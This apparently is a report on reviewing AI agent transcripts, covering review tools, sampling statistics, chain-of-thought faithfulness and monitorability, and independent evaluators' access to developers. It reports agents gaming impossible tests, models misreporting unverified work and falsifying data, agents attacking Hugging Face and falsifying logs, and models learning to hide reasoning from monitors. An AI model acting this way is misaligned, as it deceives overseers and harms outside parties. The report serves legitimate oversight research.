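LLM reviewers can probably do better now than these results suggest, because the reviewers were 2025 models and METR gave them all the same prompt without trying to improve it. However, the results may overstate how well reviewers would catch an agent that hides its cheating well, since most agents in MALT either didn't try to avoid detection or tried clumsily. METR considers a good score on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

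### Tools for review

AISI worked with the company Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, a free program for reviewing large collections of transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains that a user writes a "scanner", which can be a keyword search or a question for a language model, and Scout applies it to thousands of transcripts in parallel. Scout can also divide long transcripts into pieces and import records from several other programs, including Anthropic's coding agent. To check a scanner, the user gives Scout the correct answers for a set of transcripts, and Scout compares them with the scanner's results.

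Transluce designed Docent more for finding out why something happened. In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), Transluce investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on the public leaderboard with the same scaffold. Transluce reran the benchmark, found a gap of 11.4 points, and used Docent to compare one model's failed runs with the other's successful runs on the same task.

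This produced a likely answer in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs and the older one in 29%, and the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was ahead by 7 points. This gives good reason to doubt that the leaderboard gap reflected a loss of skill. It doesn't prove that the newer model is better, because excluding tasks with timeouts may also exclude many of the hardest ones.

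Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, is built on Scout and helps a person understand a single very long run. It turns the transcript into an interactive report with a timeline of events, token use, the work of any sub-agents, and a language model's label for each stage. AISI's *Transect* (2026) warns that these labels can be wrong or misleading, so readers need to check each one against the part of the transcript it came from, which the report links to.

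Pilditch and colleagues used Transect on the 13-million-token research evaluation. They found that the agents had spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. Neither a score nor a list of flagged messages would provide this kind of finding. However, it depends on the labels, which the analyst chooses.

Pilditch and colleagues worry that an analyst can change the question, the labels or the reviewer model until an interesting pattern appears. Transect saves these choices in its settings so that another person can repeat the analysis. An analyst could still try ten versions and publish only one.

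### What a review costs

AISI's study used GPT-4.1 to look for one statement at a time in 90 long, failed transcripts, at a cost of about £30 per statement, or 33p per transcript. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 per statement, and probably less because many were shorter. AISI scanned only a subset and spot-checked the results, and it recommends proper statistical validation to anyone repeating the exercise.

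Kirgis and colleagues argue that reviewing is cheap compared with running an agent, because a reviewer reads the full transcript only a few times while the agent has to process its growing record at every step. This is a persuasive answer to people who would rather spend the money on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that a model can be a poor agent and still a competent reader, since looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This second argument holds for behaviour that is visible in a short passage, although o4-mini missed the altered clock, which was visible in one.

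Reviewers' time is likely to be the tighter limit. A model can read thousands of transcripts overnight, but a person still has to check what it flags. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, an AI classified the agents' motives, and staff ran out of time to check its classifications carefully.

### When reviewers disagree

Using several LLM reviewers could reduce errors. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones, and a run counts as cheating if at least two of them flag it. If their mistakes were independent, the group would catch about 97% of cheating runs and wrongly flag only 0.7% of honest ones.

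Model reviewers don't make their mistakes independently. In the review of τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 tasks as faulty, but people judged at least six of these to be sound. Dubois and colleagues also cite evidence that models sometimes favour their own outputs and those of similar models. A panel made up only of one developer's models would therefore be a poor choice for reviewing that developer's agent.

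When CAISI's reviewers disagreed about a case, CAISI took this as a sign that a rule was unclear and rewrote the rule. Its final system also combines several reviewers, so that one reviewer's occasional mistake has less effect on the result.

Human reviewers also disagree, more on some questions than on others. One careful reader can establish whether a tool call failed, but deciding whether an agent's web search was cheating takes judgment, as the argument over Dreadnode's figures showed. Several people should label such cases separately. If they can't agree, a precise cheating rate is misleading, and the evaluator should publish the range.

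### What a sample can support

To estimate how often a model does something, an evaluator needs to review either a random sample of runs or every run, using a method with known error rates. METR's MALT dataset can't provide such an estimate because METR searched for runs with unusual scores and suspicious words. METR says the frequencies in the dataset aren't meaningful as base rates.

Showing that a behavior is absent or rare takes the most reading. If people read *n* randomly chosen runs and find no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. In the first invented set, the reviewer left 933 runs unflagged. If people read 50 of those at random and find no cheating, the upper limit is 3/50, or 6%, so as many as 55 of the 933 could still contain cheating. Reading 300 and finding none would lower the limit to about 1%.

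These limits assume the runs are independent. Ten attempts at one task often share a loophole, so 300 runs spread over 30 tasks provide less evidence than one run of each of 300 tasks.

The longest evaluations have few runs, each with an enormous amount to read. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, describes transcripts too large for experts to review consistently. It proposes that experts first set the criteria and milestones, then judge the evidence that automated scanners gather. This can make a handful of runs much easier to understand, though the sample is still small.

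Knowing how often a behaviour occurs, even accurately, doesn't tell an evaluator how much it changed the score. If nearly all the cheating is in runs that failed anyway, it has hardly inflated the score. An evaluator can compare pass rates with and without the behaviour, but other differences between the runs may distort the comparison. If agents that searched the web passed 60% of the time and the others 30%, searching appears to have doubled the pass rate, but agents may have searched more on certain kinds of task. Only a rerun with the searches blocked would show whether searching caused the difference.

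CAISI wants evaluators to publish their review method with their scores, even when they can't release the transcripts, and AISI asks them to report the results of their checks. For the first invented set, this might take only a few lines: the rubric, the reviewer models, 67 flags in 1,000 runs, 18 of them confirmed by people, and no cheating found in 50 random unflagged runs. A reader could calculate from this that the confirmed cheating rate is 1.8% and that the true rate might be as high as 7%.

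## Can the written reasoning and the record be trusted?

Even a careful reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion if the transcript is incomplete or false. Reviewers have three kinds of evidence about a run. A self-report is what the model says about its work afterwards. The chain of thought is what the model writes while working. The record is the system's log of what the agent did, mainly its tool calls and their outputs.

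| Evidence | How it can be incomplete | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model leaves out an action | The model calls a forbidden action allowed, or claims work it did not do |
| Chain of thought | The model acts without writing anything first | The reason the model wrote is not what led to the action |
| Record | The log misses some actions or effects | An agent alters an entry |

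Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared all three. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker said to ignore punctuation, but one test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers could tell from the files whether an agent had edited the tests or written special code for the contradictory one.

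Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of runs, respectively. The three that cheated noted the contradiction in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time.

The models' silence is more troubling than their cheating. The instructions told agents to follow the specification but also said that a task was complete when all tests passed, so an agent could reasonably be unsure which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. But a user who gives contradictory instructions by mistake needs to be told, and these models usually did not clearly do so.

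### What a model says afterwards

AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious in its cyber tests. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lied.

Models also claim work they haven't done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. After someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

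A model doesn't always correct a false claim when questioned about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research in which models worked on a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

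Models' answers about what they would do are also a poor guide to what they actually do. Before the programming tasks, Ozer and Nti gave seven models workplace dilemmas that offered a shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it, but later had the highest cheating rate of the five models in the main experiment.

Self-reports can still be useful when a model admits to something, as o3 did to METR about its plan for the graphics-chip task, because the admission gives a reviewer something specific to look for in the record. A denial, though, is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

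### What a model writes while working

AISI also examined the reasoning that accompanied each cheating action and often found no mention of the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 sets the length of its own reasoning before each action, and it rarely wrote any before an action that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model's reasoning discussed whether its plan would be cheating, and the model then carried out the plan. AISI concludes that neither self-reports nor the chain of thought is a robust way to detect cheating.

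The runs in which a model considered the rule and broke it are a setback for prevention, but they help a reviewer tell a knowing violation from a misunderstanding. In AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, as reported by OpenAI, the model often asked the user for permission before acting outside the test's scope, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its raw chain of thought showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. From its actions alone, a reviewer could have concluded that it had honestly mistaken them for the user's replies.

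Two separate properties determine how far a reviewer can rely on such a passage. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. A behaviour is monitorable if a reader can detect it from what the model wrote. If the agent in the hotel task writes that it will copy the finished repair and then does so, a reviewer can detect the copying whether or not that sentence influenced the action. But even faithful reasoning is little help to a reviewer who can't follow it.

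*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the two properties separately. In one study, models looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers suppressed a pattern in one model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that this step in the written reasoning was connected to the answer.

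Three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They matched the human grade 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. They recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses produced by the three models they graded. A human expert with the same material agreed much more closely with the original human grades, so the model graders had failed to use information they were given.

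The other study added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers the hints had changed, but so did a rule based only on the final answers. Seven analyses of the model's internal workings did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes, so the monitor's success does not show whether the written reasoning was faithful.

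These models were small by current standards, and judging a security argument is harder than noticing that an agent has copied a file. Still, the first study shows that a reviewer's failure doesn't prove the reasoning was unfaithful. METR had a related problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts. Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript, and METR worried that Sol's summaries were too charitable.

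### How reasoning can mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a readable chain of thought can be unfaithful, and a type of test for each:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it.
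- Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter the text and check whether the model's performance suffers as it should.
- The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers paraphrase the text and check whether performance drops.

No single test catches all three problems, so a good score on the hint test, for example, is little evidence about hidden wording. The written reasoning can also become hard to read as models drift away from standard English. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on misaligned agents that included plain-language interpretations next to the original reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow.

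Some developers release a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text, which adds another source of error. According to Li and colleagues, a summary may leave out hesitation and changes of mind, or make the argument look more coherent than it was. A reviewer who reads a summary may therefore miss that the raw text expressed doubt about whether an action was allowed.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models' correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. The experiment did not monitor the models or put pressure on what they wrote. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that a monitor able to check only conclusions will pass every such case.

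### When written reasoning is most useful

A language model can do only a limited number of sequential steps of computation before it has to write something down, so it works through longer chains of dependent steps by writing intermediate results and reading them back. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) bases its approach on this. Monitoring works only if the chain of thought contains the reasoning behind any harmful action that requires reasoning, in a form the monitor can read.

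There is some evidence that long tasks meet this condition better than short ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required a chain of thought. The paper's own models with swapped reasoning kept much of their accuracy until the problems became large, so solving the smaller problems apparently didn't depend on the right written steps.

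OpenAI's tests support the same conclusion. In these tests, a monitor answers questions about what a model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it tried to exploit a scorer. The monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores about 0.86, and one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI found that scores generally rose as models wrote longer chains of thought, and that monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

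The July attack on Hugging Face was a favourable case for reading the agents' written reasoning, because the attack took days of planning. Some of the agents were trying to falsify the record of their actions, but METR noticed that they did not seem to be trying to manipulate this reasoning, which a reviewer could also have read.

Written reasoning is much less useful as evidence for the copying run in the hotel task. An agent can find a finished repair and copy it with a few commands and almost no thought, so the list of files it opened is better evidence than its reasoning. But an agent that fails a task on purpose may take the same actions as one that lacks the skill, and only its reasoning might show the difference.

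Even in long runs, a reviewer needs to read the reasoning together with the answer. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol tasks in which its tools didn't work. Sol's reasoning identified the problem and often included a plan to disclose it, but its final answer sometimes presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases because the misleading claim appeared only in the answer.

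### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The tests included ordinary conditions, in which nobody encouraged the model to evade a monitor. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, including empty or nearly empty ones, that left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

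But length doesn't explain everything. In one test, a patient's opinion about a diagnosis influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning read as if the model had reached the conclusion independently. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's reasoning tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's more often described it as a way around the restriction. Astra's wording makes the reviewer's job harder, though OpenAI doesn't regard it as necessarily deliberate concealment.

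Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In the patient test this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often. Despite this gain, monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor, and Sol may be better at following its own style of reasoning, which could account for a little of the difference.

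OpenAI says that Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that a model must write down the reasoning behind a complicated action.

OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, while Sol managed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. The old reassurance that models are bad at shaping their reasoning on request no longer applies to Astra, though a model with this ability won't necessarily use it to mislead anyone.

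Other developers report smaller or less clear changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models but still finds its reasoning legible and informative. Google DeepMind also found no more controllability than in Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length. Anthropic found slightly more controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. The companies use different tests, so we can't use these results to rank their models.

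Media reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which lets a model do more internal processing before it writes. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, and it is quite confident that architecture does not account for Astra's greater controllability. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

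OpenAI justified the release by pointing to its alignment tests, in which Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In one simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The drop is encouraging, but some of it could reflect missed cases if monitors find Astra harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results reinforce the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

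### Why training should leave the reasoning alone

Many safety researchers urge developers not to reward or punish a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought. A model that is penalized for writing about cheating can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Rewarding reasoning that looks good creates the same problem.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises several experiments that support this advice. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that models penalised for bad reasoning still exploited their scorers but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. When McCarthy and colleagues penalised particular pieces of text, the models learned to encode their reasoning. In 2026, Haskins and colleagues trained models only on documents that described a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the text.

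Transcript reviewers' verdicts could create the same pressure. Suppose a developer trains a model on the hotel task, where an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and a copied repair always passes. The developer adds an LLM reviewer and cancels the reward for any run it flags. The reviewer catches 90% of copying when the model writes that it is copying, but only 20% when the model doesn't mention it. For simplicity, assume the reviewer never flags an honest run.

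Open copying now earns a reward in 10% of attempts, honest work in 40% and silent copying in 80%, so training would favour silent copying. If the reviewer could catch 70% of silent copying from the record of files opened, it would earn a reward in only 30% of attempts, and honest work would be rewarded most often. The danger that training will favour silent copying is greatest when the reviewer relies on the model's own words to detect cheating.

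An outside reviewer's verdicts can have this effect too, if a developer uses them to grade training runs or keeps adjusting a model until the reviewer stops objecting. Either way, the developer could end up with a model that hides its misbehaviour. It is safer to use the findings to repair the environment, for example by removing the later version of the hotel program, and to keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training. Those reviewers can then check whether the model has improved or has only learned to satisfy the others. Davies and Bearman also suggest running faithfulness tests before and after the later stages of training, to see whether that training made the reasoning less faithful.

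METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had refrained from training against the chain of thought and had detected and reported the misbehaviour. METR might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A model could also behave better only because it recognises a test, as peralice's small experiment with Fable 5.2 suggested. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation is not enough to settle the matter, and that deep access to the developer's internal systems is needed.

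Avoiding direct training pressure on the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but the controllability of that reasoning still rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is investigating why. The increase coincided with the model's growing ability to act without writing out its reasoning, so some of it may be a side effect of making the model more capable.

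### What the system recorded

The record is usually the best evidence of what an agent did, because it doesn't depend on the model's own account. But a log of commands doesn't show all their effects. If the agent in the hotel task runs a script that repairs the billing code and also deletes reservations, the transcript may show only the script's name and the word "done".

Records also have ordinary gaps. In the Hugging Face investigation, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because sandboxes had been reset, and some seemed to end early. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR had to reconstruct it. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool-call entries. As far as METR could tell, these were all small-scale, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

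An evaluator should treat the transcript as something the agent may have influenced, just like the files it submits. Even a log written from outside the sandbox can contain false entries, so the evaluator needs a second source to check it against. This can be a record of network traffic, the logs of any service the agent used, or a copy of the final files. The second source has to be stored where the agent can't change it, because an agent that can change one log on a machine may well be able to change another.

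METR used a check of this kind to find out how complete its material was. It took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The method worked because OpenAI had stored the messages separately from the transcripts.

A reviewer can also rerun the logged commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compare the outputs. Differences don't prove tampering, since outputs can vary with the time or with chance, but they need an explanation. A random sample can be enough to show that a collection of transcripts has a problem. If 7% of the transcripts contain a false entry, a sample of 50 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer will notice the false entry only if the second source covers the altered action.

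Such checks also help when the three kinds of evidence disagree. Suppose the agent in the hotel task says it wrote the repair itself, its reasoning discusses only leap years, and the transcript shows no access to the later version of the program. If the sandbox's separate file log shows that the agent opened that version just before submitting an identical file, the reviewer has good reason to reject the pass and distrust the rest of the transcript.

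## What do independent reviewers need to see, and what are they given?

The sandbox's file log would reveal the copied repair in the hotel task, but only to a reviewer with access to the log. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. So far they have usually decided which outsiders may see it, for how long, and what those outsiders may publish.

### Why outsiders should read the evidence

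A developer has a large financial stake in its test results, because good scores help it sell models and signs of dangerous behaviour can delay a release or worry investors. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Shortly before that, it was deciding which parts of an outside report on its research the public could read.

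Developers can be honest despite this conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their own agents' attacks on outsiders, in embarrassing detail. But readers who see only what a company chose to publish can't tell whether it left out something worse.

Companies can also misreport evidence by accident. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of a model. One person left a question blank, and Anthropic's summary counted the blank as a negative answer. METR (2026), which reviewed the report, called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The miscount was small, but Anthropic published it without noticing.

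Developers accept the principle of independent review. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI calls independent evaluations critical and wants them as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Outside specialists may also think of tests that the developer's staff did not.

However, an independent reviewer who gives a model an unrealistic task learns as little from it as the developer would. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said it is very difficult to make sure that results show much beyond the settings of the test.

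### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the transcript, the files and perhaps an afternoon to judge one run of the hotel task, but much more to judge a developer's claims about a model.

| What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts, including failed runs | Whether the agent earned its passes, and how often it tried to cheat |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether the agent knew that it was breaking a rule |
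| Prompts, scaffold and scorer | Whether a false pass came from the model, the scaffold or the task |
| Facts about training | Whether a clean transcript reflects good behaviour or learned concealment |
| Records of internal incidents | Whether one bad run is part of a pattern |
| The model itself | Whether the agent would act differently if the situation changed |
| Time and computing power | Whether finding nothing means much |
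| Freedom to publish | Whether the public would hear about an unwelcome finding |

Reviewers can easily overlook facts about training because transcripts don't contain them. If a developer doesn't reveal that it trained a model to make its reasoning look good, a reviewer may mistake well-hidden misbehaviour for honesty.

Incident records matter for a similar reason. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and an outsider who has studied only one incident can't confirm or dispute it.

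A reviewer also has to be free to reach no verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models Apollo has tested for deception and sabotage, and the entry for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. That is more useful to readers than a lukewarm pass, because they know the question is still open.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the release candidates. This sort of access lets evaluators run their own tasks and keep their own transcripts, but it doesn't show them how the model behaves inside the company.

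METR got somewhat more for GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the finished model, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought. It also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* and shared incidents from the model's use inside the company. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

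METR's conclusions about cheating are well supported because it ran the tasks itself and could examine the runs and decide which passes to reject. Its conclusions about OpenAI's monitoring are much weaker. METR saw incidents that OpenAI had caught and chosen to share, and it couldn't tell from these how many the company had missed.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public material. METR can freely publish conclusions based only on public information, so OpenAI's veto covered the findings that other people were least able to check.

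### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation gave outsiders a different kind of access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to find out why its agents had attacked another company. They read transcripts of runs that OpenAI had launched, so they depended on OpenAI to find and supply the transcripts.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was a good one because so many of the tasks were impossible, but a developer also has an interest in an answer that puts some of the blame on the benchmark.

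The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. METR therefore could not check OpenAI's claim that its new monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before the breach. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

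The original plan was for two days on site. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way would consist largely of attackers, regardless of what the other agents had done. METR pointed out that the material was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit, so its account would have been much poorer if OpenAI had held the reviewers to the original two days.

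Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the text were all ordinary English, three people reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for six days, would get through fewer than three million tokens, or perhaps one long transcript. The reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Sol made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One copy left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that summarised this transcript did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second copy look at the case, that copy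 replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

METR found no evidence that Sol had lied to it, but admits that it might not have noticed. A model from another developer would be a natural choice to read the transcripts as well, but OpenAI might then have had to send them in raw form to a competitor's servers. A model with public weights would avoid that problem because it could run on OpenAI's premises.

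The analysis used about $400,000 of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and let it use Sol without the cyber filters, which had interfered with the work. Without this help, METR could not have done the work in six days.

METR could not use the unreleased research model that had powered most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. Anthropic had rerun edited transcripts on Mythos 5, but METR couldn't do the same with this model, so its account of why those agents acted as they did depends mainly on what the agents wrote.

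OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR included labeled paraphrases of some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

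### Does this count as independence?

Critics answer that it doesn't, because the company under review controls too much. It chooses which reviewers to invite, what they may ask and what they may publish. Even if it never uses its right to redact, it can decline to invite a reviewer back or stop providing free computing. Few people would consider a financial audit independent if the client had these powers.

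METR's account gives this criticism some support. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, although they stand by their substantive claims. METR's willingness to disclose these influences makes its report more trustworthy, although the influences themselves make it less so.

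Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the investigators examine. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The article also quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI agents he used for the analysis often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. This is a fair criticism of the findings' reliability, but a fully independent team would have had the same trouble with the same transcripts.

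METR partly agrees with its critics. It warns readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", but considers the evaluation an excellent step forward. It wants to work out the practical details of outside evaluations before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It also calls the Hugging Face investigation an excellent precedent.

The results so far support METR's view that this access is worth having. METR published an explanation of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate exercise in which METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Outsiders would have found this flaw very hard to discover without seeing the system's code.

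Under these terms, a developer can remove findings but has little reason to remove favourable ones, so a fault that appears in a report is probably real, while the absence of faults is weaker evidence. A redaction statement reduces this problem if the reviewer can write it freely. In the monitoring exercise, which overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. OpenAI had agreed to noticeably different rules with the same two organisations for the Hugging Face investigation that summer.

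### Why developers hold material back

Trade secrets are the reason developers give most often. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but experienced evaluators are scarce, and those who see several companies are best able to compare them.

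Raw reasoning is especially sensitive because a competitor could train its own model on it. Transcripts of a model's everyday use can also contain staff conversations or customers' private data, which the staff and customers never agreed to share with a reviewer.

Security is a harder problem, because outside testers have had accidents too. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills, ran evaluations that were supposed to be offline but had internet access because of a configuration mistake. A developer that lends a powerful model with its safeguards off to several outside groups has to trust each group's sandbox. That is a good reason to have reviewers test the model on the developer's own systems, but not to refuse to show them stored transcripts.

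Anthropic has given a further reason for redaction, in this case of METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that heavy redaction makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about.

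McCandlish may be right, but readers can't tell. The details that would help a competitor are often the same ones a reviewer needs to judge the danger, and Reuters reports that this has already led to arguments and redactions.

On-site reading solves part of the problem, because a secure room protects raw reasoning from copying without hiding it from the reviewer. In the monitoring exercise, the two outside researchers had escorts and used computers that never left OpenAI's building, but they could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. Escorts may make employees less willing to speak openly, so this arrangement suits reading better than interviews.

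Sampling would help where there is too much material to share or it is too private. The developer could give the reviewer a list of every run, without its contents, and let the reviewer choose which ones to open, since a clean sample would prove very little if the developer had chosen it. The reviewer would still need a way to check that the list was complete, such as comparing it with computing billing records.

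### What the September pledges promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. These embedded evaluators would have about as much access as an employee. They could watch training, talk to staff and see how the company builds and uses its models, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

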